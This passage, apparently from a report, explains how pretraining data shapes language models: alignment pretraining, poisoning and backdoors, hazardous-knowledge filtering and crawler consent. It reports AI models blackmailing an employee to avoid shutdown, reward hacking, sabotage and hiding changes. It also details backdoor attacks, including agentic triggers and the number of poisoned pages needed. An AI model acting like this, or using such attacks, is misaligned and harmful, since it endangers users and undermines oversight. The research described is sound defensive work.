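Before any correction, the model trained with 4chan was more toxic than the one trained without it. After correction it was less toxic in every row. The result for strong steering is less impressive because the model's loss rose to 3.23, which means it had become much worse at predicting normal text. Weak steering and preference training are fairer comparisons, since they left the two models with almost the same loss. When 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data, the benefit of steering shrank.

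Li, Chen and colleagues also tested two simple ways of labelling toxicity, putting either a score or a sentence before each text. These lowered toxicity to 22.0 and 19.0 on the same prompts, but had little effect on those from *RealToxicityPrompts*. The models trained with 4chan data also seemed to resist attacks slightly better. With strong steering, adversarial prompts succeeded 38.5% of the time against the 4chan model and 46% against the model without it, but with 200 prompts, that difference could easily be due to chance.

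The results are a good reason to test how filters affect the finished assistant, not only the base model. They are much weaker evidence that developers should add abusive text. The models were tiny, and 4chan differs from C4 in more than toxicity. It also contains a lot of informal conversation, so a fairer test would include a model trained with the same amount of polite forum text. The benefit also depends on keeping the steering on. If someone downloads the model trained with 10% 4chan and turns the steering off, it is more toxic than the model trained without 4chan.

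## Do models learn how to behave from what is written about AI?

The web also contains a lot of text about AI, from descriptions of films about murderous computers to research papers on how AI systems might deceive their developers. A model trained on this text may absorb expectations about how machines behave, just as it absorbs stereotypes about people. Developers then tell the model that it is an AI.

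Alexander Turner, a researcher at DeepMind, raised this worry in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025). His hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment is that training a model on predictions that AIs will misbehave makes it more likely to misbehave. He wanted developers to change their training data, and didn't ask pessimists to stop writing. He has called the idea "pretty hypothetical", according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

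### The mechanism, and an objection

A base model given the prompt "You are an AI assistant, and your operators plan to shut you down tonight" has to continue the text by predicting what such a system would do, based only on what it learned from the corpus. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, call the resulting mixture of good and bad conduct the model's alignment prior. They think it forms through out-of-context learning, in which a model absorbs statements during training and later acts on them even though the prompt doesn't mention them.

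As a simplified example, suppose the model assigns a 70% probability to the AI in the prompt being a loyal assistant and 30% to it being a film villain. If loyal assistants resist shutdown 2% of the time and villains 80%, the model will describe resistance in about 25% of its continuations. Text that shifts the odds to 90% and 10% would lower this to about 10%, without teaching the model anything new about either character. Post-training can also shift the odds, and the main dispute is how much of the original prior remains afterwards.

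Some readers warned the AI Futures Project that its scenario of a misaligned AI could help to bring one about. The group's reply, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, came out when Claude 4 was current, before the experiments described below. The group argued that post-training matters far more than pretraining, noting that Claude doesn't act like the Terminator and seems to share its developer's interest in altruism and animal welfare, which few fictional robots do. They expected reinforcement learning to become even more important and to cause a different problem, because an agent rewarded for finishing hard tasks may learn to treat its instructions as obstacles.

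The forecasters also discussed a 2025 Anthropic experiment by Hu and colleagues. Models fine-tuned on invented documents claiming that Claude often reward-hacks (games the scoring of a task instead of doing it) reward-hacked more often than models fine-tuned on documents claiming the opposite. But even simple post-training aimed at the model's behaviour removed most of the effect. The forecasters added that one more story is a tiny fraction of the training text, and that if such stories did matter, developers could filter them out or add a million stories about AIs that behave well.

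### A controlled test

Tice and colleagues tried both remedies. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text from DCLM, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. There were four versions:

- The unfiltered model got the ordinary text.
- The filtered model got the same text without documents that matched a list of AI-related terms, such as "Skynet" and "OpenAI". The list flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, which the researchers replaced with repeats of what was left.
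- The misalignment model got the unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AIs behave badly.
- The alignment model got the unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AIs behave well in the same situations.

One percent of the pretraining text is 5 billion tokens, or about 40,000 novels' worth, so the experiment provides little evidence about the influence of any single story. The documents were written as news articles, research papers, lectures, science fiction and film plots. Each described an AI facing a choice and explained why it rejected the alternative.

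To test the models, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on writing about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, the worse of which would help the AI gain power, avoid shutdown or reach some other goal. In one question, based on the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions, which came mainly from articles. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, which came from a textbook. The table shows how often each model picked the worse action before and after post-training.

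| Model | Base, articles | Base, held-out textbook | Post-trained, articles | Post-trained, held-out textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Misalignment | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Alignment | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

The alignment model's result is the most convincing because the improvement carried over to the held-out questions. The misalignment documents had a much smaller effect on the base model, and no effect on the held-out questions. Removing text about AI helped less than adding good examples, perhaps because the filtered model was trained on hardly any examples of an AI facing a serious choice.

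The 14-point gap between the unfiltered and filtered base models is harder to interpret. The blocklist also removed many documents about software, biology and the military, so the models' training data differed in more than stories about AI. The unfiltered model was also the most likely to choose an answer by its position. Tice and colleagues asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50%, and a weaker preference for one position would pull a score towards 50%. This may account for some of the unfiltered model's 45%, but it can't explain the alignment model's 9%.

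### What post-training left

Post-training followed the recipe for Olmo 3, with about 2 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of answers but no reinforcement learning. Afterwards, the alignment model still behaved much better than the others. Even when the researchers told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the worse action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Further fine-tuning on code and multiple-choice questions didn't push the models back towards their base behaviour, although the elasticity theory predicts that it would.

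However, this was a weak test of the claim that post-training matters more, because the safety examples mostly taught the models to refuse dangerous or toxic requests, while the questions were about deception and power. The researchers blame this mismatch for the alignment model's slight decline after post-training. They also tested the Allen Institute's finished 7-billion-parameter models, neither of which had trained on the new documents. OLMo 2 chose the worse action on 17% of the article questions and OLMo 3 on 15%, almost as good as the alignment model's 13%. Those models differ in too many ways for us to know what made them better, but evidently a developer can get a similar score without the new documents.

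The oddest result is that post-training left the misalignment model better than the unfiltered one, at 27% against 35%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour made it easier to correct, as in the experiments with toxic forum posts. But when they added the misalignment documents only late in training, the advantage disappeared:

| When the documents were added | Misalignment, base | Misalignment, post-trained | Alignment, base | Alignment, post-trained |
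|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (the unfiltered model) | 45% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Throughout | 51% | 27% | 9% | 13% |
| Midtraining only | 67% | 45% | 6% | 24% |
| An extra billion tokens at the end | 74% | 46% | 1% | 15% |

Documents added late in training changed the base model most, and late misalignment documents left it worse than the unfiltered model even after post-training. If exposure to misbehaviour generally made it easier to correct, the models that got these documents late should have improved too, unless the exposure has to come early. Something else may have affected the misalignment model, because its score improved sharply at the start of midtraining, while it was still getting misalignment documents. The researchers couldn't explain this improvement. They trained each version only once, and their error bars cover changes in prompt wording but not differences between training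 runs.

Adding half a billion tokens of alignment documents at the very end of training worked nearly as well as spreading ten times as many throughout, so developers can try the method on an existing base model. The method slightly reduced general ability, with the average score on seven benchmarks falling from 49% to between 45% and 47%. It also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.

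### The same documents in a larger model

In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), Tomek Korbak and colleagues tried the late version on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They started three runs from the same pretrained model. One trained on 230,000 of Tice's alignment documents, about 340 million tokens, another on as many misalignment documents, and the third on neither. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on maths, programming and other reasoning problems. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't obscure the documents' effect.

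On Tice's questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, with the alignment model best and the misalignment model worst. The differences were smaller than in Tice's experiment, and even smaller on the textbook questions.

The differences between the models mostly disappeared in seven tests of written answers, which included real ChatGPT conversations chosen because they tend to elicit deception. The alignment and misalignment models scored about the same on five of the seven. The alignment model did better on a blackmail scenario, and the misalignment model did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. Neither did worse than the model without extra documents on any of the tests.

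In the agent tests, models could secretly break rules, or cheat on programming tasks that had no honest solution. The alignment model behaved best of the three on some tests and worst on others, and the averages didn't differ significantly. OpenAI concluded that its alignment documents hadn't meaningfully improved the model.

The chat results suggest a different effect from the one Turner described. If models simply imitated the AIs in their training text, the model trained on misalignment documents should have behaved worse than the one trained without them. Korbak and colleagues speculate that both kinds of document made the model more sensitive to questions of good and bad conduct, and that reinforcement learning could then build on this sensitivity.

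### Blackmail and the pretrained model

Anthropic took up the question after its own models misbehaved in testing. In one simulated test, an AI agent reads a company's emails and learns that an employee who is about to shut it down is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in up to 96% of trials. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considered three explanations. Safety training might have rewarded this behaviour by mistake, the model might have generalized badly from training on other tasks, or safety training might not have covered such situations, so that the model behaved as it had learned to in pretraining.

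They favour the last explanation. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model used no tools, so it had little practice in behaving well as an agent. They think the model read the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way science fiction often does. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. This fits the idea that post-training had tied good behaviour to a particular character, although the model still behaved badly fairly often when the AI was called Claude.

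Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that a scaled-down version of post-training lowered the rate of misbehaviour slightly and then stopped helping. If safety training had been rewarding blackmail, the rate should have risen. But that run concentrated on safety data, so it is a weak test of whether training on other tasks contributed to the misbehaviour.

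Kutasov and colleagues also changed the prior directly. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, the document that describes the values and character Anthropic wants Claude to have. The stories weren't about blackmail or similar temptations. After the same generic chat training, this model misbehaved significantly less in the tests than one not trained on the stories. Training on a larger set that combined stories with documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

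This shows that text about AI can change how a model acts in an unrelated scenario. It is weaker evidence about where the blackmail came from, because good examples could reduce bad behaviour whatever its source. Filtering science fiction out of Claude's pretraining text would be a more direct test, but it would be expensive.

The gains also lasted through reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues took four versions of a smaller model, three of which had trained on the constitutional documents, and trained them all further on tasks designed to make them harmless. The versions that started out better remained better afterward. However, the models still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, as did Claude Opus 4.5, a finished product.

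Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios much like the test, so this result doesn't measure the effect of the documents. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. A follow-up from Anthropic describes other failures in simulated workplaces, such as altering records and hiding a change to a program.

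### Why the results differ

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI | Kutasov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 6.9 billion parameters | Similar to o4-mini | Claude Sonnet and Haiku class |
| Added text | AIs choosing well or badly in risky situations | The same documents | Claude's constitution, and stories about admirable AIs |
| Amount | 5.5 billion tokens, or 0.5 billion late | 0.34 billion, late | 0.014 billion in the first story test, late |
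| Later training | Conversations and pairs of answers | Reasoning problems, no safety training | Conversations, then reinforcement learning for harmlessness |
| Main tests | Two-option questions | The same questions, chat and agent tests | Simulated dilemmas for agents |
| Effect at the end | Large | Clear only on the questions | Large |

A few million tokens of stories made a difference at Anthropic, while 340 million tokens of scenarios made almost none in OpenAI's realistic tests, so the amount of text can't fully explain the different results. Nor can timing, because both companies added the text late. However, OpenAI suggests that it might have needed more of this text, or to add it earlier.

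The type of test explains more. Tice's held-out questions cover new situations, but they still offer two actions and concern the dangers that AI safety researchers discuss. OpenAI found that the effect shrank as its tests became less like the documents. Blackmail is an exception, because alignment documents helped with it at both companies. The scenario reads like a story about a threatened AI, so text about AI may influence behavior more there than in an ordinary programming task. This can't be the full explanation either, since constitutional training also improved Claude's scores in a broader automated assessment.

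The kind of text probably matters as well. When Kutasov and colleagues trained directly on good behaviour, ten thousand examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the tests lowered misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also discussed the AI's values, the rate fell to 3%. A much smaller set of conversations in which the AI advises a person facing an ethical dilemma did about as well as the best of these. Training on the reasons for an action seems to carry over to new situations better than training on the action alone. But Tice's documents also gave reasons, so this can't fully explain OpenAI's result.

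Results also differed for fiction. Tice and colleagues rewrote old novels so that, for example, Huckleberry Finn had a kind AI companion, but this helped their models much less than the scenario documents did. They point out that most of a novel is plot and scenery, and that a small model may not be able to apply lessons from everyday situations to dangerous ones. Anthropic's stories described the AI's thoughts and feelings as it made decisions, and its models were more capable than those of Tice and colleagues. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure which features of their stories mattered.

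It may also help if the text is about the character that the model will later play. Anthropic's documents described Claude, the character its post-training then taught the model to play, whereas the scenario documents are about various invented AIs. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested a similar idea in *Alignment midtraining for animals* by training versions of Llama 3.1 8B on a few thousand synthetic documents. When some of the documents claimed that AI assistants naturally develop empathy for other creatures, the models showed more concern for animals than when the documents promoted animal welfare without mentioning AI.

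In a separate experiment, a model trained on such documents scored 77% on a test of concern for animals, compared with 40% for one trained on questions and answers about the subject. The first model had an advantage, because the documents supplied about 27 times as many relevant tokens. After 2,500 examples of ordinary instruction training, the models scored 48% and 42%, and after 5,000 both scored about 52%.

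The effect that Tice and colleagues found survived later training on millions of examples. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training matters, because they had added their documents to a model that was already an assistant, while Tice and colleagues started from base models. But Brazilek and Tidmarsh also started from a base model in their experiment with AI-related documents, and instruction training still greatly reduced the scores, although reinforcement learning did not. The amount of text may be a simpler explanation, because a few million tokens are much easier to override than half a billion.

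These results only partly answer the AI Futures Project's objection. Post-training can override what a model has learned about AI, and OpenAI's tests suggest that it usually does in realistic work. But post-training has to cover the relevant situations, and Claude 4's safety training didn't cover agents.

Models may just be getting better at recognizing tests, and none of the experiments rules this out. Many of the added documents describe AIs being observed or facing a temptation, and tests present similar situations. Korbak and colleagues say they didn't control for this. Better test recognition could even explain why OpenAI's alignment and misalignment documents both improved some chat scores, since both kinds describe the same situations.

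## Can a model be changed by planting or withholding certain texts?

Tice and colleagues changed a model's behavior with documents that made up 1% of its training data. They were training the model themselves, so they could add as much text as they liked. An outsider can only publish pages and hope that a crawler collects them, but a few hundred pages may be enough for a narrow change. Developers can also withhold text on subjects such as biological weapons so that a model never learns what the text contains.

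### Poisoning and backdoors

Data poisoning means tampering with a model's training data to make the model misbehave. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from model poisoning, in which the attacker also controls the training procedure and passes on a finished model. In the first demonstration on a deep neural network, researchers digitally added stickers to stop signs in the training images, and the trained network then misclassified signs with a sticker.

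The sticker is a trigger, and the hidden response to it is a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until the trigger appears, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal it. In a language model, the trigger can be a phrase, and the response can be anything from an insult to a harmful command.

Anyone can publish on the web, so developers who train on it accept text from strangers. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the Wikipedia text that ends up in training sets. A later paper equates this with 0.27% of Dolma, a training set of 3 trillion tokens, which looks much too high. English Wikipedia has about 3 billion tokens, so 6.5% of it is about 195 million, or less than 0.01% of Dolma, though that is still far more than some attacks need.

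### 250 documents

Experimenters used to assume that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%, so a larger corpus would take more planted documents to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 to 260 billion tokens. Half of the runs followed the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, and the others trained the two smaller models at half or twice that ratio.

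The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each corpus, meant to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger. They measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output. A rise of 50 is enough for a reader to notice the damage. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size.

The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the largest corpus, or about one token in 620,000. The table compares the 250 documents with the number an attacker would need to fill 0.1% of each corpus.

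| Corpus | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600 million parameters) | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 260 billion tokens (13 billion parameters) | 0.00016% | 155,000 |
| 23.8 trillion tokens (Beam, not tested) | 0.0000018% | 14 million |

If attackers need a fixed number of poisoned documents, larger training sets make attacks easier, because there are more places to publish and the work stays the same. If they needed a fixed percentage of the training set, its growth would protect large models, since one person could write 250 web pages but hardly 14 million.

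Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which makes up for the dilution. Ordinary text also never contains the trigger, which probably helps the attacker because the model gets no examples of anything else following it.

The minimum number of documents needed isn't known precisely, because the experiment tried only three quantities. The minimum could have risen from 110 to 240 across the model sizes without changing the result. However, the backdoors appeared at similar points in training at every size, especially with 500 documents, which suggests that any rise is small.

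In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German when it saw a trigger phrase. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point, with planted text making up between 0.1% and 5% of the data. Success again depended on how many planted examples the model had processed, and phrases that resembled the trigger rarely set it off. The pattern also held when they fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests if a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

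As the researchers continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the trigger for the language-switching backdoor gradually worked less often. The backdoor faded at different speeds depending on how they had spread the planted examples through training, but they compared only three arrangements and found no clear rule. A developer therefore can't assume that a long run of clean text will remove a backdoor completely.

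### From gibberish to harmful actions

A poisoned model that acts on a user's computer could do much more damage than one that only outputs gibberish. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether planted text could make an agent run a command chosen by an attacker. They pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which planted documents made up 0.1%. They then turned the models into agents by fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, all on clean data.

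(Hu and colleagues write that the earlier backdoors had also survived post-training. Souly and colleagues say that they didn't test this.)

The researchers used two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to put in the agent's input, and the other was a type of ordinary text that could occur in a user's request. The table shows how often the finished agent produced the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts.

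| Parameters | Ordinary text as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The 92.7% rate counts any success in 32 attempts, so the rate for a single attempt could be only about 8%. Even that rate would be serious in a product with many users. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on normal tasks, so a developer who looked only at benchmark scores would not have noticed the poisoning.

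This attack took far more text than the gibberish backdoor. At 0.1%, Hu and colleagues planted about 500,000 documents. When they cut this to 2,500 and used the rare string, the largest model produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts. Those 2,500 documents contained slightly more text than the 250 in the earlier study. The result comes from a single training run, and a run with twenty times as many documents gave a lower rate, 0.8%. The evidence that a few hundred documents are enough therefore applies to simple behaviours tested before post-training.

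In both studies, the planted documents went straight into the training mix. On the real web, they would first have to get past deduplication and quality filters. If a filter passed 1.6% of pages, as DCLM's did, and passed planted pages at the same rate, an attacker would need to publish about 16,000 pages to get 250 through. Pages full of gibberish would probably pass less often. But Hu and colleagues' most effective documents read like ordinary technical prose, and an attacker could write pages to pass a filter. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Victoria Graf and others, which found that planted content can get through realistic processing of web crawls.

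The effect on models with hundreds of billions of parameters is also unknown. Hu and colleagues expect them to be at least as vulnerable, because attack success rose with model size in every comparison, but the largest model they tested had only 4 billion parameters. Their training didn't include a midtraining stage, which might weaken a backdoor by adding a large amount of selected text at the end.

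Developers can favour sources they trust and screen the rest, though a filter would have to catch nearly every planted document. Hu and colleagues think checking what an agent does is more practical. No matter how the attacker hides the trigger, the agent still has to run the harmful command, and a separate program can block it or ask the user first.

### Removing hazardous knowledge

Developers usually withhold text to keep a model from helping someone build a weapon. Refusal training is a weak defence for an open-weight model, because fine-tuning easily undoes it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning weapons-related material in the first place.

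The researchers looked for documents on dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. A language model first extracted key terms from 24,453 papers on the subject. A program then flagged every pretraining document that contained at least two of the terms, which was 8.42% of the total. In an optional second step, a small classifier checked the flagged documents, and those it classified as harmless went back into the corpus. The whole process used less than 1% as much compute as training the model.

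The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The strong filter removed every flagged document. The weak filter did the same in pretraining, but in midtraining it used the classifier and removed 4.96% of documents, compared with the strong filter's 9.36%. The team repeated a little of the remaining text for each filtered model so that it trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one.

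The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of fairly harmless facts related to dangerous ones. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% without any knowledge of biology, and the team had trained the unfiltered model only until it passed 50%. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a second version of the test in which the model rated each answer separately, so it couldn't compare them.

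The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version. They did worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, but not as badly as models treated with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal vectors for a topic. Filtering did not noticeably lower scores on general tests outside biology.

Filtering's main advantage was that it was harder to undo. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of biology text they had removed. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models protected only by post-training. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method, but it didn't restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

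Three hundred million tokens is only about 0.05% of what the models had trained on. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such fine-tuning run would cost about $50 if the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues concede that the compute is cheap but argue that the obstacle is obtaining the text. WMDP's documents and test questions, which cover biology and other fields, cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a truly dangerous collection might be harder to assemble. Nobody has measured how good such a collection would have to be.

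The most important limit is that a filtered model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. A filtered model that can search the web could therefore find much of what its developer removed. Circuit breaking made models worse at using text in the prompt, so it complements filtering, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The researchers point out that anyone with the search tool could also read the passages directly, which limits how much the model adds.

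They also tried replacing the removed text with false information. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. They suspect that text that resembled biology writing made the models better at guessing.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or delete a whole page. Suppose a developer wants a model without medical knowledge, and a long article about a flood includes one paragraph on treating cholera. The filter must either delete the article, including its material on rivers and drainage, or leave the cholera paragraph in. Small passages can matter. GPT-2 learned to translate some French from the small amount left in its corpus after OpenAI filtered out non-English pages.

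Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed only the relevant tokens. They did this in two ways. In loss masking, the model still receives the flagged tokens as context, but they don't count towards the loss:

loss = −Σ mₜ log p(token t given the tokens before it) ÷ Σ mₜ

where mₜ is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other. Training then never rewards the model for predicting the cholera paragraph, although it can use the paragraph to predict what follows. In the stricter method, removal, a placeholder also replaces each flagged token, so the model never receives it at all.

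The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because models small enough for their budget couldn't do anything dangerous. They wanted to remove a model's medical knowledge but keep its knowledge of biology. To find the medical tokens, they trained a small classifier that reads the text on both sides of each token, since "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. In tests on models with 521 million parameters, filtering out individual tokens reduced knowledge of biology less than filtering out whole documents did, for the same loss of medical knowledge.

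They then trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, because an unfiltered model gains more medical knowledge from extra compute than a filtered one does. At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute. For token removal, that fraction was less than a seven-thousandth. By the 6ND rule, the largest model took less than a thousand times as much compute as the smallest, so the second figure apparently depends on extending the curve for unfiltered models below the smallest one, which makes it less reliable than the first.

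Measuring the loss on medical text also favours loss masking, because masking acts directly on that loss. Rathi and Radford therefore gave the largest models medical exam questions. On two sets of questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores and did not change their scores in other subjects.

Maiwald and colleagues found the same trend with size in protein models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. This made predictions about viruses worse, especially in larger models, but hardly changed predictions about other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the ability for less than $80, even in the largest model. Most of the relevant sequences are public, so an attacker wouldn't face the shortage of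 text that O'Brien and colleagues rely on.

### What developers say they remove

Anthropic published *Enhancing model safety through pretraining data filtering*, by Yanda Chen and colleagues, in August 2025. According to Rathi and Radford, Chen and colleagues trained classifiers to find and remove whole documents to suppress a model's abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

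Most other leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, also report some filtering for safety. But according to O'Brien and colleagues, none of the developers who had mentioned filtering for harmful content by mid-2025 gave precise details of what or how much they removed, or how they checked the result. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a model's ignorance of a subject comes from its corpus or from later training.

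Developers of biological models are more specific. The training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus). The training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) cautions that such models may represent the missing knowledge internally even when their ordinary outputs don't show it.

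### Objections and replies

Filtering can remove useful knowledge along with dangerous knowledge. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* deleted one document in twelve, and most of those documents can't have been dangerous. A gap in knowledge that matters to a vaccine researcher would barely affect scores on general benchmarks. Token filtering removes less useful knowledge, but it still removes some, because some facts are both useful and dangerous. Rathi and Radford suggest offering the public a filtered model and giving trusted users a full one. A developer could make the full version by training the filtered one further on the removed text.

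A developer can also avoid training two models by confining the hazardous knowledge to a small group of parameters during pretraining, then deleting those parameters from the public version. Maiwald and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment with this approach on language models of up to 5 billion parameters.

Classifiers also make mistakes. If a corpus contains 100,000 hazardous documents and a filter catches 99% of them, 1,000 remain. That is four times the 250 it took to plant a backdoor, though the remaining documents would probably have less effect than that ratio implies, because the 250 all taught one simple pattern, while the 1,000 would contain many different facts, and models learn rarely mentioned facts badly. Still, Rathi and Radford showed that even a small increase in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by setting the classifier to remove more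 borderline text, but this somewhat reduced the model's performance on everything else.

Some researchers worry that filtering a model's training data makes it harder to control, since models trained without toxic text were sometimes worse at recognizing and avoiding it. O'Brien and colleagues think this problem affects tendencies such as rudeness, which don't require precise information, but not scientific facts. Rathi and Radford's results partly support them. After models were trained to refuse medical questions, the one pretrained with individual tokens removed refused about twice as many of these questions as the unfiltered one, without refusing ordinary requests more often. The one pretrained with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

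The hardest objection to answer is that a capable model might work out what its developers removed by combining general biology with a few leftover documents or search results. The protein experiments provide a little evidence on this. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of virus, the models got worse mostly on those families, so they depended on having examples from each one. But fine-tuning a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins restored part of its ability to predict the effects of viral mutations, so the model evidently already knew enough to recover some of the missing knowledge.

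Those models can't reason or look things up, and the largest language model in these filtering experiments had 6.9 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that filtering might become more effective only up to some model size, then less effective. They argue that it would still help, because a model that has to work out dangerous information must do much of that in its written reasoning, which gives a monitoring program more to detect. That safeguard only covers models that the developer runs itself.

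## Who may decide whether a text is used for training?

Developers decide for themselves what to filter out of the training data, such as hazardous biology, but the people who write the text have much less say in whether it is used. A website's owner can ask crawlers to stay away, try to block them, sell a licence, or sue afterwards. How well these measures work depends partly on whether copyright law requires permission for training, which courts in the United States and Europe are still deciding.

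### Requests, barriers and contracts

Site owners usually refuse through robots.txt, a small public file that lists crawlers by name and the parts of the site they should not fetch. An owner can use the lines `User-agent: GPTBot` and `Disallow: /` to ask OpenAI's training crawler to fetch nothing, and can list Common Crawl's crawler under the name CCBot. Google-Extended is a name that a site can list to keep its pages out of Gemini's future training and out of some of the answers Gemini bases on web pages, though it is not a separate crawler.

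A robots.txt file can't stop a crawler. Ziff Davis, which publishes Mashable, claimed that GPTBot's activity rose on some of its sites even though their robots.txt files excluded the bot, Courthouse News reports. It sued OpenAI under a law against circumventing any technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed that claim, comparing robots.txt to a sign that asks visitors to keep off the grass. *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes Stein's conclusion that the instructions are "merely requests". Stein also refused to let Ziff Davis add allegations about how the industry treats these files (*In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025). The decision covers only circumvention, not whether copying the articles infringed copyright.

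A site can instead refuse to send pages to a crawler or put its articles behind a login. Both can block access, but a server can only turn away crawlers it recognizes, and a crawler can give a false name.

All these controls apply to a website rather than to a text. In July 2026, three publishers and the novelist Scott Turow sued Google over the books used to train Gemini. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Faces Class Action Over Books Used To Train Gemini*, the plaintiffs allege that publishers had supplied some of the copies for services such as Google Books, and that others reached Common Crawl from pirate sites. No setting on a publisher's own website affects either route. Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content* reports that The New York Times and a group of regional newspapers similarly accuse Brave Software of scraping news and selling it to AI companies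 for training. Courts haven't ruled on the allegations in either case.

A publisher can enforce a paid licence only against the company that signed it. In Digiday's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense*, David Buttle, founder of a coalition of publishers that negotiates AI licences, lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta, Perplexity and Mistral among the companies with such deals. A publisher that none of these companies wants to pay still has to rely on robots.txt.

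### How many sites refuse?

In 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, audited the websites behind C4 and two other corpora. It found that in a single year, robots.txt files had come to restrict about 5% of all the text in C4 and 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sites. Terms of service restricted about 45% of C4. Crawlers check robots.txt automatically but generally don't process terms of service, so many owners had stated restrictions that crawlers would not detect.

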